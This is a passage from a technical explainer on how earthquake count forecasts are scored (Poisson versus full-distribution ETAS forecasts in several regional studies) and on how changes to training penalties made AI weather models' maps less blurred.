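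The branching ratio is the average number of earthquakes that one earthquake triggers directly. In the simulations it was about 0.96, so a background earthquake and all its descendants form a family of 25 on average. Most families are much smaller and a few are very large, because the number of earthquakes that one earthquake triggers depends strongly on its magnitude.

A short calculation shows how heavy the tail is. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the chance that an earthquake exceeds the smallest magnitude by at least *u* units is $10^{-bu}$, with *b* close to 1. Suppose such an earthquake directly triggers $C\,10^{\alpha u}$ others on average. Then the chance that an earthquake triggers more than *z* others on average is

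$$\left(\frac{z}{C}\right)^{-b/\alpha}.$$

*Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (Li, Zhang and Sornette, 2025) estimated *b* at 0.85 in south-western China and found that counts per cell had a power-law tail with an exponent of about 1.02. Doubling the count therefore only about halves the chance of exceeding it. But 20 or more events are about 700 million times less likely than 10 or more under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.

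Seismologists disagree about which formula describes the counts best. Kagan derived the negative binomial distribution from a branching model in which large earthquakes produce smaller ones. *Probability distribution of forecasts based on the ETAS model* (2017) shows that the exact distribution for ETAS is very complex, but that a negative binomial can approximate it. Li and colleagues consider the negative binomial family too restrictive for the irregular distributions that aftershock cascades produce. Kagan's theory partly reconciles these views, because it predicts that the sizes of earthquake clusters follow a power law until the main shock nears the largest possible magnitude. It also implies that counts of the very largest earthquakes are nearly Poisson, so an expected number loses less information about those earthquakes than about moderate ones.

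### One model scored in two ways

Nandan and colleagues measured how much the Poisson assumption lowers a forecast's score by scoring two versions of a single ETAS model's forecast. They simulated about five million catalogues, or lists of earthquakes, for each test period. One version used the simulated frequency of every possible earthquake count in each cell. The other assumed a Poisson distribution with the average count from the same simulations. Both versions had the same mean in every cell, so any difference between their scores came from the shape of the distribution.

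The researchers first used ETAS to generate a synthetic 200-year catalogue for an area of 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres. They made their forecasts with the same parameters that had generated the catalogue. Starting with 30 years of training data, they forecast the next period, then added that period to the training data, and repeated this for 20 periods. They did this for every combination of two period lengths (one and five years), five magnitude thresholds from 1 to 5 and five cell widths from 10 to 1,000 kilometres, which makes 20 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 experiments.

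The distribution version scored better in nearly all the periods. Its lead was larger with smaller cells and, except at the highest magnitude threshold, in periods with more earthquakes. A better score was very likely from the start, because the distribution version was close to the true distribution, which gets the best log score on average. The experiments are therefore more useful for showing when the gap is large than for showing which version scores better.

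One surprise can produce a very large gap in score between two forecasts with the same mean. Suppose a cell's expected count is 0.01 and a sudden sequence brings 50 earthquakes. The logarithm of the probability of that count is −379 under a Poisson distribution, but about −16 under a negative binomial distribution with the same mean and *k* = 0.001. The Poisson forecast scores 363 lower in that single cell, or 7.3 lower per earthquake. If no earthquakes occur, it scores less than 0.01 lower.

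The distribution version has a practical weakness that the mean version lacks, because even five million simulations can miss some possible counts. A count with a true probability of one in ten million has a 61% chance of appearing in none of them. A forecaster who used the raw frequencies would then give that count zero probability, and the log score penalty would be infinite if it occurred.

Nandan and colleagues therefore smoothed the frequencies. They replaced each simulated count with a bell curve centred on it and cut off below zero, then took the area under the curves over each whole number as that number's probability. The curves were narrow where simulated counts were common and wide where they were rare. To set the overall amount of smoothing, they held out 10% of the simulated counts and found the setting that gave those counts the highest probability. They did this for 100 random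 splits and averaged the resulting settings.

### The same comparison in California

For the real test, Nandan and colleagues used Californian earthquakes above magnitude 2.95 and CSEP's grid of 7,682 cells, each 0.1 degrees wide. They let the ETAS parameters vary from place to place and re-estimated them for each forecast, using only earlier earthquakes. The test periods ran from 1999 to 2016 and lasted either one year or five. The five-year periods overlapped, so they are not independent tests.

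The researchers calculated each forecast's information gain by subtracting a reference forecast's log-likelihood from its own and dividing the difference by the number of earthquakes. The reference was a Poisson forecast with the same rate in every cell. They also included a competing 2007 model by Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson, which declusters the earthquake record, smooths the remaining earthquakes' locations into a map, and scales the map up to the full earthquake rate.

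The distribution version of ETAS beat both the mean version and the rival in every period and at every magnitude threshold. The mean version usually beat the rival too, but the rival matched or slightly outscored it in the one-year tests for 2000, 2001 and 2014.

The two versions differed most after large earthquakes. The distribution version gained about 4.5 per earthquake in 1999, the year of the magnitude 7.1 Hector Mine earthquake, and about 5.2 in 2010, the year of the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake. These gains mean that the forecast multiplied the likelihood by about 90 and 180 per earthquake, respectively. The mean version did much worse in those years, and its performance also dropped in 2003, when the San Simeon earthquake struck, and in 2014, during a swarm in north-west Nevada.

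Those two gains are measured against the uniform reference forecast, so they do not isolate the value of the full distribution. They also come partly from the reference's Poisson assumption. In the cell with 50 earthquakes, the term ln 50! subtracts 148 from the log-likelihood of every Poisson forecast, or about 3 per earthquake, whatever the forecast's mean. A forecast with a heavy tail avoids that penalty even if it contains no special information about where earthquakes will happen.

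The comparison with the 2007 rival model also needs care. Nandan and colleagues gave ETAS a realistic spread but left the rival with a Poisson one because, they argued, its construction assumes a Poisson distribution. They could have widened the rival's distribution too. The tests that compared the two models' means are a fairer guide to which better predicts the rate of earthquakes, and ETAS did better in most of those.

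### Was the old score unfair?

Nandan and colleagues criticised CSEP more strongly, saying its score was arguably "improper" because it favoured models that assume Poisson counts and forced other forecasters to submit forecasts they did not believe.

The formula does not support the charge as far as means are concerned. The term $\ln y!$ is the same for every forecast, so it cannot affect a ranking. If we drop it and reverse the sign to get a penalty, each cell contributes

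$$S(x,y)=x-y\ln x.$$

Let *Y* be a count with mean *m* and any distribution. The expected penalty for a forecast *x* is $x-m\ln x$, and its slope is $1-m/x$. The slope is negative when *x* is below *m* and positive when *x* is above it, so the expected penalty is lowest at *x* = *m*. The score is therefore consistent for the mean, even if *Y* does not follow a Poisson distribution.

Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, defend mean forecasts on the grounds that a team gets its best expected score by reporting its model's mean, whether that model is heavy-tailed or Poisson. In that sense, CSEP's old rankings were fair to both kinds of team.

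The score gives no credit for forecasting the spread correctly. For a cell with a mean of 2, the best expected penalty is 2 − 2 ln 2, or about 0.61, whether the counts are Poisson or negative binomial with *k* = 0.1. A team that knows which distribution is correct scores no better than one that does not. Nandan and colleagues are right that this hides much of what ETAS can forecast, but it is a different fault from rewarding teams for reporting means they don't believe.

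A fair ranking of forecasts also needs more data when the counts vary more. In one cell, the difference in penalty between two forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ has variance $(\ln(x_1/x_2))^2\operatorname{Var}(Y)$. The variance of the count is 42 in the negative binomial cell and 2 in the Poisson cell, so separating the same two forecasts with the same confidence takes 21 times as many independent cells in the negative binomial case.

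The Poisson assumption caused problems in CSEP's other tests, as Brehmer and colleagues acknowledge. The number test, or N-test, checks whether the total number of earthquakes is plausible given the forecast, and the L-test does the same for the likelihood. Both originally tested the means and the Poisson assumption together, so a forecast with perfect means could fail because the counts were not Poisson.

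Suppose a region has 100 independent negative binomial cells, each with a mean of 2 and *k* = 0.1. The expected total is 200. A Poisson distribution with that mean has a 95% range of about 173 to 228, but the true total has a standard deviation of 65. A forecaster who knew every mean exactly would therefore fail an N-test that uses the Poisson range about two times in three.

### The case for mean forecasts in Italy

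Brehmer and colleagues applied their methods to five models for Italy. Two were versions of ETAS, one was another short-term clustering model, and two were weighted averages of the other three. Each day, every model gave the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above over the next seven days in each of 8,993 cells. The test covered 5,514 days between 2005 and 2020.

| Model | Average Poisson score, $x-y\ln x$ | Average squared error |
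|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by logistic regression | 2.69 | 0.8421 |
| ETAS (Lombardi and Marzocchi) | 2.71 | 0.8407 |
| Average weighted by past likelihood | 2.73 | 0.8437 |
| ETAS (Falcone and colleagues) | 2.80 | 0.8459 |
| Short-term clustering model | 3.02 | 0.8465 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. Both scores are consistent for the mean, yet they rank different forecasts first. Brehmer and colleagues explain why with a simple decision. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and saves *b* for every earthquake that occurs. It is worth taking when the expected count is above *c*/*b*. Each consistent score is a weighted average of the losses from acting on the forecast at every possible threshold *c*/*b*. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while the Poisson score gives most weight to very small ones. Expected weekly counts in a single cell are usually far below 1, so the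 researchers consider the Poisson score more relevant for earthquakes.

CSEP used a T-test to judge whether a model's lead was more than luck. The researchers found that this test estimates the variance of the score difference incorrectly, and they knew of no case in which its p-values are valid. They recommend the Diebold–Mariano test instead, which allows for the correlation between overlapping weeks. On that test, the best average's lead over the best ETAS model was not significant, but the short-term clustering model was clearly worse than all the others.

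The study also checked calibration and found that the better ETAS model's expected counts mostly agreed with the average number of earthquakes that followed. Three of the other models tended to forecast too many earthquakes where their expected counts were low or moderate, and too few where they were high. Mean forecasts can therefore be tested in useful detail without any assumption about the spread.

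Brehmer and colleagues give several practical reasons for keeping means. Many existing models report only means, which are easier to communicate and can be added across cells. The expected count for Italy is the sum of the expected counts for its 8,993 cells, but separate distributions for each cell don't determine the distribution of the national total. Brehmer and colleagues still agree with Nandan and colleagues that forecasts of the full distribution would be best.

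The defence is strongest for decisions like the precaution in their example, where each additional earthquake adds the same amount to the precaution's benefit. It is weaker for decisions that depend on a threshold, because ranking models on their mean forecasts doesn't show which one gives the right probability of crossing it.

### Testing whole simulated catalogues

CSEP has since developed tests for forecasts that consist of many simulated catalogues. Such forecasts preserve the full spread of outcomes in each cell and the dependence between cells. The study by Nandan and colleagues treated cells as independent even when it scored a full distribution for each cell, although one aftershock sequence can easily cover several neighbouring cells.

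Savran and colleagues tried the new tests on the 2019 Ridgecrest sequence in California, which included a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in July. They tested UCERF3-ETAS, which includes maps of known faults, and a simpler version without them. Each model produced 100,000 simulated catalogues for each of the eleven weeks after the main shock.

The new number test finds where the observed count falls among the simulated counts. In the first week, 829 earthquakes occurred within the area and magnitude range of the test. The model with faults had a median simulated count of 925 and a 95% range of 751 to 2,482, while the model without faults had a median of 956 and a range of 756 to 3,906. The observed count was low but plausible under both. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 925 has a 95% range of only about 865 to 985, so the old test would have rejected a forecast of 925.

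Over all eleven weeks, however, both models failed because the observed count fell near the lower end of the simulated counts too often, when it should have fallen evenly across their range. In ten of the eleven weeks, the most common simulated count was above the observed count, and the average excess was about 50%. Five of the forecasts were within 20% of the observed count. Savran and colleagues attribute the excess to parameters based on averages for all of California, whereas the Ridgecrest aftershocks triggered unusually few aftershocks of their own.

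The forecasts also had location errors, with too many aftershocks in cells where the models gave low rates. This was partly because ETAS forecasts new earthquakes near old ones and the researchers updated the forecasts only once a week. Replacing the Poisson assumption does not fix these errors, but it keeps researchers from mistaking them for the effects of too narrow a spread.

A single earthquake sequence provides little evidence about the far tail of a forecast. The two models produced nearly identical catalogues in typical cases and differed mainly in rare ones, such as a rupture on the Garlock fault that spreads to the San Andreas fault. About 7% of the simulations from the model with faults included a large rupture on a known fault. Savran and colleagues estimate that a clear difference between the models would appear in about one sequence in 20. A forecast of the full distribution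 can therefore contain important claims about disasters, and forecasters may wait decades to check those claims.

*Pseudo-prospective testing of 5-year earthquake forecasts for California using inlabru* (Bayliss, Naylor and colleagues, 2022) compared simulated catalogues with grids of expected counts from the same models over three five-year periods between 2006 and 2021. The simulated catalogues did better because they included more of the uncertainty about the models and because the tests no longer assumed Poisson counts. This is encouraging, but a wider distribution passes a consistency test more easily even if it is no more informative.

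### When the outcome is beyond every simulation

Li and colleagues encountered the limits of simulation on AoyuX, an online platform for testing earthquake forecasts in China. They forecast each of the 288 months from 2000 to 2023 in the Sichuan–Yunnan region, simulating 100,000 catalogues per forecast. They compared two ETAS models, one with the same background rate everywhere and one whose background rate varied by location.

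The magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake struck on 12 May 2008. That month, the region had more earthquakes than in any of the simulations at all five magnitude thresholds, from 3 to 5. Smoothing with bell curves could not solve this, because it gave almost no probability to counts so far beyond the simulated range.

The researchers tried three ways of handling counts beyond the simulated range. They extended the distribution with a power law fitted to the top 30% of the simulated counts, gave any such count a fixed probability of one in ten billion, or left these cases out. The choice noticeably changed one model's lead over the other, especially at the lower magnitude thresholds.

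Li and colleagues recommend the power law. A fixed probability creates a bias when a count is beyond the range of one model but not the other, because only one of them gets the arbitrary value. Excluding cases based on their outcomes has the problem that Lerch and colleagues identified in weather and economic forecasts, and here it also removes the months when a forecast matters most.

The power law is better founded, but the probability it gives for the Wenchuan month depends on what share of the simulations it is fitted to. For earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above, the model with a varying background gave the observed count a probability of $10^{-23.4}$ when the researchers fitted the top 10% of the simulations, $10^{-17.3}$ with the top 30%, and $10^{-12.1}$ with the top half. The model with a constant background gave the count a higher probability than the varying model when they used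 the top 10% or 20%, and a lower one when they used 30% or more. A score for that month therefore depends as much on the extrapolation as on the models.

All these probabilities are also far too small to believe. An event with a probability of $10^{-17}$ a month would not be expected even once in the age of the universe. At that same magnitude threshold, the count for the whole region was beyond the counts in every simulation in about 1% of months. If the simulations had represented the real process, this would have happened at most once in 100,000 months. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ETAS itself is partly the cause, because it leaves out the slow build-up of stress on faults and had no comparable earthquake on that fault in its training data.

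A mean forecast avoids the extrapolation because $x-y\ln x$ is finite whenever *x* is above zero. This makes models easier to compare, but it does not make the forecast more useful to someone who needs to know how likely such a month is.

Over all 24 years, the model with a varying background did better at magnitude thresholds of 3 and 3.5 and in tests of the entire region. Its advantage was greatest in places that had earthquakes of magnitude 5 or above. With higher thresholds and smaller areas, there were too few earthquakes to tell the models apart.

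### Neural forecasts of rare busy weeks

Neural networks can forecast both a mean and a spread, but earthquake data are often too sparse to show whether they forecast the spread well. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Igilik, 2026) examines weekly counts of earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 and above in 17 large cells across the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains. Its neural network predicted both parameters of a negative binomial distribution for each cell and week.

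The main test covered 144 weeks and 2,448 cell-weeks (one cell for one week), of which only six were busy, meaning they had three or more earthquakes. Igilik added up the probabilities each model gave for a cell-week being busy and compared the total with the number that occurred. After fixing the code and training settings, Igilik repeated the test on new data from January 2024 to September 2026, which contained seven busy cell-weeks.

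| Forecast | Busy cell-weeks expected in main test (6 occurred) | Busy cell-weeks expected in new data (7 occurred) | Error of the means in new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETAS, Poisson | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.592 |
| ETAS, negative binomial | 4.45 | 4.16 | 0.592 |
| ETAS with aftershocks simulated within the week | 5.47 | 5.16 | 0.590 |
| Neural network, negative binomial | 1.99 to 8.55, depending on seed | 5.84 | 0.570 |
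| Linear model, negative binomial | 4.84 | 15.2 | 28.2 |

The error in the last column is the average deviance, which is twice the Poisson score $x-y\ln x$ plus a term that depends only on the outcomes. It is identical for the two ETAS forecasts in the first two rows because Igilik gave them the same means. But the expected number of busy cell-weeks in each test was less than one under the Poisson version and about four under the negative binomial version. This difference, which a score for means cannot detect, comes from one extra parameter fitted to past data and shared by all the cells.

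Giving the network a separate spread parameter for every cell and week brought no clear benefit. In the main test, the network overestimated the number of cell-weeks with two or more earthquakes by more than ETAS with the single shared parameter did. Simulating the aftershocks within each week also gave a realistic number of busy cell-weeks, but overestimated the total number of earthquakes in the main test by about a quarter.

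Igilik's paper replaced a May 2026 version and withdrew or corrected several of the earlier claims, including that the network's deviance was 8.6% lower than a linear model's. Once the linear model had a separate baseline for each cell, the gain fell to 3.4% and was not statistically significant. All of that gain came from one cell-week out of 4,420, and without that cell-week the network was slightly worse than the linear model.

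Igilik also withdrew a claim that the network's CRPS was 12.5% lower for cell-weeks with five or more earthquakes, because there were only six such cell-weeks and four were in the same cell. It removed a table of results from a single random seed because five of the six effects in it changed sign across five seeds. The earlier version had included earthquakes down to magnitude 3, although the catalogue misses many below 4.5. With that lower threshold, the Poisson ETAS forecast seemed to underestimate busy cell-weeks by a factor of 2.8 rather than 8.3.

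In the new data, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in January 2024 led to 45 earthquakes in one cell in a single week, more than twice the highest count in the training data. The linear model then forecast as many as 9,957 earthquakes in one cell-week, while ETAS forecast too few. Igilik had fitted ETAS separately to each cell, and this cell had only 30 recorded earthquakes in 14 years. For the week after the 45 earthquakes, ETAS forecast an average of 0.076, and eight occurred. A wider distribution reduces the log-score penalty for such a miss, but users of this forecast would still have expected a quiet week in the middle of an aftershock sequence.

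## Why did AI weather models draw maps smoother than real weather, and what changed that?

Weather forecasters have decades of global maps for training neural networks and a new map every few hours for testing them, whereas large earthquakes are too rare to train or test a network's forecast distribution well. By 2023, networks trained on those weather maps were competing with the best physics-based forecasts, but the maps they produced were visibly smoother than real weather. The main cause was the way developers penalized errors in training, and newer models use different penalties.

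### Small errors and weather ensembles

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes its estimate by combining a short-range forecast with observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft (*From observations to forecasts*, ECMWF, 2026). The estimate always contains errors, which grow because a small change in the wind moves heat and moisture to a different place, and that changes the wind again.

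If an error doubles every two days, an error of 0.1 degrees becomes 0.8 degrees after six days and 3.2 degrees after ten. Halving the error in the starting estimate would then keep the forecast useful for only two more days. Real errors stop growing once they are as large as the ordinary differences between one day's weather and another's, and by then the forecast contains little information about the day being forecast.

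Since the 1990s, weather services have dealt with this by running ensembles, which are sets of many simulations that each start from a slightly different estimate of the current weather (Kitsios 2024, *AI weather models beat traditional forecasts*). If 15 of 50 simulations bring a storm to a city, the forecast probability is 30%. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell 2026) describes a shared archive that has let researchers compare the ensembles of different weather centres for two decades.

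ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, has 50 members with altered starting states. The alterations come from a set of parallel estimates of the current weather and from a calculation of which small errors would grow fastest (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*). ECMWF also adds random changes to the forecast model because the model's equations are approximate. Every member is a complete map of weather that could plausibly happen.

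### Why squared error produces a blurred map

GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind released in 2023, takes two recent weather maps and predicts the map six hours later, then uses its own predictions as inputs for the next step. Its developers trained it to minimise squared error at every point on the map. The mean has the lowest expected squared error, so the network learns to predict the average of all the maps that could follow.

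Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second is equally likely to hit town A or town B, and the other town will be calm. The average map shows winds of 20 metres per second in both towns, which cannot happen. It also shows no hurricane-force winds (about 33 metres per second or more), although one of the towns is certain to get them.

| Forecast map | Squared error if the storm hits A | Squared error if it hits B | Average |
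|---|---|---|---|
| Full storm at A, calm at B | 0 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| Calm in both towns | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Half-strength storm in both towns | 800 | 800 | 800 |

A forecast that puts the full storm at A when it hits B is penalized twice, once for the false storm at A and once for the missing storm at B. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A realistic storm in the wrong place therefore scores twice as badly as no storm at all, and the impossible map with two weak storms has the best average score.

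Training on absolute error would not solve the problem, because the forecast that minimizes it is the median at each point. If the storm were equally likely to hit any of three towns, each town would have a two-thirds chance of calm, so the median map would show no storm anywhere.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a more general calculation. Let the real variation in some feature of the weather have a standard deviation of 1, let the forecast variation have a standard deviation of σ, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The expected squared error is

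$$1+\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma,$$

which is lowest at σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, variation of a realistic size gives an error of 1, the same as no variation, and half-size variation gives 0.75. The network therefore does best by shrinking whatever it can only partly predict.

The same calculation applies separately to weather patterns of each size. Forecasters can predict a pressure system thousands of kilometres wide many days ahead, but small features become unpredictable much sooner. Training on squared error therefore removes fine detail first, and more of it as the forecast goes further ahead. Subich and colleagues also found that a GraphCast model learned to smooth small features early in training, then only partly restored them as it learned to predict them.

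### What the first models lost

These models were trained to minimize squared error, which blurred their maps, and they were then scored on the same measure, which hid the blurring. *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (Trotta, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast had a lower squared error than ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast in about 90% of comparisons.

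Subich and colleagues measured the lost detail by finding the shortest wavelength at which a forecast kept at least 75% of the real variance. GraphCast's grid points are less than 30 kilometres apart, but in its five-day forecasts that wavelength was about 1,250 kilometres, much larger than a hurricane. Five days before Hurricane Ian in September 2022, GraphCast placed the storm within about 125 kilometres of its true position but made it far too weak. Its forecasts of that summer's tropical cyclones were also too weak on average, and the error grew with the length of the forecast.

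Averaging also distorts quantities calculated from the map. If a wind of 10 metres per second is equally likely to blow from the east or the west, the average wind is zero, even though the speed is certain to be 10. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that wind speeds calculated from GraphCast's forecasts were much too low on average, as expected from averaging.

One possible remedy was to run GraphCast many times from altered starting states, as weather services do with physics-based models. When Price and colleagues tried this, the ensemble was consistently overconfident and beat ENS on only 27% of the measures they checked. Each run was still close to an average over possible futures, so the runs differed too little.

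Subich and colleagues instead changed the training penalty. For a single feature, squared error is the same as

$$(\sigma-1)^2+2\sigma(1-\rho).$$

The term $(\sigma-1)^2$ penalises variation of the wrong size, and $2\sigma(1-\rho)$ penalises variation in the wrong place. The model can reduce the second penalty by making σ smaller, so it is rewarded for blurring its maps. The researchers replaced the σ in the second term with the larger of σ² and 1, so shrinking the variation below its real size no longer reduces that penalty. They applied the new penalty separately to patterns of each size.

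They then retrained GraphCast for about 26 days on a single graphics processor (GPU). Its effective resolution at long range improved from 1,250 to about 160 kilometres. Its cyclones were about as strong as those in its training data, and its errors in their positions did not increase. Trotta and colleagues mention that maps may also be smooth because networks of GraphCast's type tend to make neighbouring points more alike with each added layer. But the retrained model had the same layers, so the penalty must have caused most of the blurring.

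A sharp map still shows only one possible outcome. In the two-town example, the retrained model would have to put the storm in A or B, and its map wouldn't show that the other town was equally at risk. To get probabilities, forecasters need a model that draws a different possible map each time they run it.

### Turning noise into a possible map

GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, does this with diffusion, the method behind many image generators. It starts with a map of random noise. A neural network takes this map and the two most recent weather maps as input, and removes a little of the noise. After many of these steps, the result is a sharp prediction of how the weather will change over the next 12 hours. GenCast adds this change to the current map to get the next one, and makes a 15-day forecast by doing this 30 times. Starting again from different noise produces another member of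 the ensemble.

The network learns to recover a real future map from a copy with a known amount of noise added. GenCast avoids the blurring seen in GraphCast's maps, even though its penalty is also squared error, because the noisy map contains clues about which future to draw. Those clues become stronger as the noise is removed.

The two towns show how this works. Write a full storm as 1 and calm as 0. In the version of diffusion that Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, the noisy map is

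$$x=(1-t)X+t\varepsilon,$$

where *X* is the real future map, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 at each point, and *t* falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (no noise). If the noisy map has values $x_A$ and $x_B$ in the two towns, the odds that the storm is at A are

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(1-t)(x_A-x_B)}{t^2}\right)\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

At *t* = 1 the storm is equally likely to be at A or B, so the network's best guess is again a half-strength storm at each. If the value at A is 0.5 higher than at B when *t* = 0.5, the chance that the storm is at A is 73%, and the best guess is a wind of 29 metres per second at A and 11 at B. If the gap has grown to 0.8 by *t* = 0.2, the odds that the storm is at A are about nine million to one, and the best guess is a full storm at A and calm at B. The network still predicts an average at every step, but by the end the maps it averages are nearly identical.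 With different starting noise, the storm would have ended up at B, and over many runs each town gets the storm half the time.

Price and colleagues checked the result on Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GenCast's individual maps had realistic detail at every scale, both one day and 15 days ahead. The average of 50 GenCast maps was blurred, much like GraphCast's single map.

### Rewarding closeness and spread

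A second group of models produces each map in one pass through the network, which is much faster. They include ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS, NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and Google DeepMind's FGN. During training, the network receives the same weather maps several times, each time with different random numbers, so it produces several different forecasts. The developers score these forecasts with CRPS, the score for whole distributions that equals absolute error for a point forecast.

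For *M* forecasts $x_1,\dots,x_M$ of a quantity whose real value turns out to be *y*, the penalty is

$$\frac{|x_1-y|+\dots+|x_M-y|}{M}\;-\;\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome. The sum in the second term counts each pair of forecasts once, so the term subtracts half the average distance between pairs, which rewards spread. The table gives the expected values at town A for three ways of forecasting the storm, with winds in metres per second.

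| Forecasts for town A | Distance from outcome | Reward for spread | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 or 40, with equal probability | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 or 60, with equal probability | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The blurred forecast and the correct distribution are both an average of 20 away from the outcome, so distance alone cannot separate them. The reward for spread gives the correct distribution the better score. Exaggerating the storm to 60 increases that reward, but it increases the distance from the outcome by more.

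Two forecasts are enough for training. With *M* = 2, the penalty is zero if the outcome falls between the forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. The network can't keep the penalty at zero by always making one forecast very high and the other very low, because it generates both in the same way from independent random numbers. Half the time both would be very high or both very low, and the penalty would be huge.

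Dividing by $M(M-1)$ rather than $M^2$ makes the score "fair", which means that on average it equals the score of an infinitely large ensemble. With two members, dividing by $M^2$ would halve the reward for spread and push the network towards forecasts that are too narrow. But the fair score also has a flaw, because it gives no penalty when one of two forecasts is exactly right, however wrong the other is. Lang, Alexe and colleagues avoided this in AIFS-CRPS by combining 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary score, which divides by $M^2$.

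The models differ in how they use the random numbers. AIFS-CRPS draws separate ones for every point on its internal grid. FourCastNet 3 uses noise patterns that vary smoothly over the globe, at several sizes and speeds (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025, *FourCastNet 3*). FGN uses only 32 random numbers for the whole planet at each step (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*). To represent uncertainty about the model itself, its developers also trained four copies of the network from different starting weights, and each copy produces an equal share of the ensemble.

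### Correct in every town and wrong on the map

These models usually calculate the penalty at each location and then average over the map, which does not guarantee realistic maps. Suppose one coin toss determines whether town A gets the storm and a separate toss determines whether town B does. Each town then has the correct 50% chance, and the penalty in each is 10, the lowest possible. But a quarter of the maps have two storms and another quarter have none.

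*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) demonstrated the same problem with waves. The outcome was a wave of a certain length whose peaks could be anywhere, and the forecasts were waves of the same height. Forecasts with much longer or shorter waves scored as well as those with the correct length, because the range of values at any single point was the same.

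Their remedy is to score large and small patterns separately. If *D* is an operation that smooths a map and *S* is the location-by-location penalty, the version with two scales is

$$S(Dx,\,Dy)+S(x-Dx,\;y-Dy).$$

The first part compares the smoothed forecasts with the smoothed outcome, and the second compares the detail that smoothing removed. In the two-town example, smoothing is like adding the two towns' winds, and the real total is always 40. The model with one storm per map also always gets 40, so its penalty is zero, while the model with two coins gets 0, 40 or 80, for an expected penalty of 5.

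When they used this penalty to train AIFS-CRPS, the maps had more realistic fine detail, but the usual skill scores barely changed. Without the penalty, the maps had too much small-scale variation, the opposite of GraphCast's fault, and contour lines wobbled where real ones were smooth. Bonev and colleagues took a similar approach with FourCastNet 3, adding a CRPS penalty on the strength of the patterns at each wavelength.

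FGN does well without any such addition. Its training penalty scores each location separately, yet it beat GenCast by an average of 8.7% on CRPS for regional averages and 7.5% for regional maximums. Alet and colleagues suggest that the 32 shared random numbers explain this. These numbers control 87 million output values, so the model cannot randomize each location independently, and the easiest way to get every location right may be to learn how locations vary together.

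This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A model with one shared coin could predict storms in both towns on heads and in neither on tails, and still score perfectly in each town. Something else in the network's design must favour realistic combinations, and Alet and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't guarantee them. FGN's maps of some variables also have a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the shape of the network's internal grid.

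### Skill, calibration and running cost

Both remedies produced ensembles that beat the physics-based one on most measures.

| Model | Training method | Result on CRPS | Time for one 15-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | Physics-based | Baseline | About an hour on 96 processors |
| GenCast | Diffusion | Better than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 measures | 8 minutes |
| AIFS-CRPS | CRPS | 5–20% better than ENS for most variables above the surface | 4 minutes |
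| FourCastNet 3 | CRPS, with a wavelength penalty | Better than ENS and close to GenCast | 1 minute |
| FGN | CRPS | 6.5% better than GenCast on average | Just under 1 minute |

The AI times are only a rough guide because they are for a single GPU or similar chip, and the hardware differs. ENS also has a finer grid. GenCast's 97.4% comes from the preprint, while the *Nature* version gives 97.2%, according to Nature Asia. Those results were for 2019, but Alet and colleagues found that GenCast's advantage over ENS held in 2023, with both models starting from the data available to forecasters at the time.

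The advantage extends to some rare events. Price and colleagues considered a heatwave extreme enough to occur only about once in seven years at a given place, and assumed that preparing for it costs a twentieth of the damage prevented. GenCast's forecasts had 1.9 times the economic value of those from ENS when used to decide when to prepare. FGN predicted tropical cyclone tracks about as accurately three days ahead as GenCast did two days ahead, although part of that gain came from FGN's shorter time steps.

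To check calibration, meteorologists often divide the ensemble's spread by the typical error of its average. The ratio should be close to 1, and a lower value means the ensemble has too little spread. GenCast and FGN both had ratios close to 1. AIFS-CRPS had too much spread outside the tropics for some variables. Lang, Alexe and colleagues think the cause was its use of altered starting states from ENS, which needs larger alterations because its forecasts are less accurate. FourCastNet 3 had slightly too much spread on the first day, then somewhat too little, and was well calibrated at longer range.

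The choice of remedy may matter less than expected. Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, built a model called ATLAS that forecasts on a coarse grid and then restores the fine detail. They trained the same basic network with diffusion, CRPS and a third method related to diffusion, and all three worked well. The version trained with the third method beat GenCast on most variables.

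Park and colleagues found that networks trained with CRPS to jump three or five days ahead in one step began to memorise their training data. The researchers added a training task of predicting the same future map with a noisy copy of it as a hint. With FGN's design, this lowered CRPS by 9% for three-day jumps but by less than 1% for 12-hour ones. The final model can run without the hint, so it still needs only one pass for each forecast.

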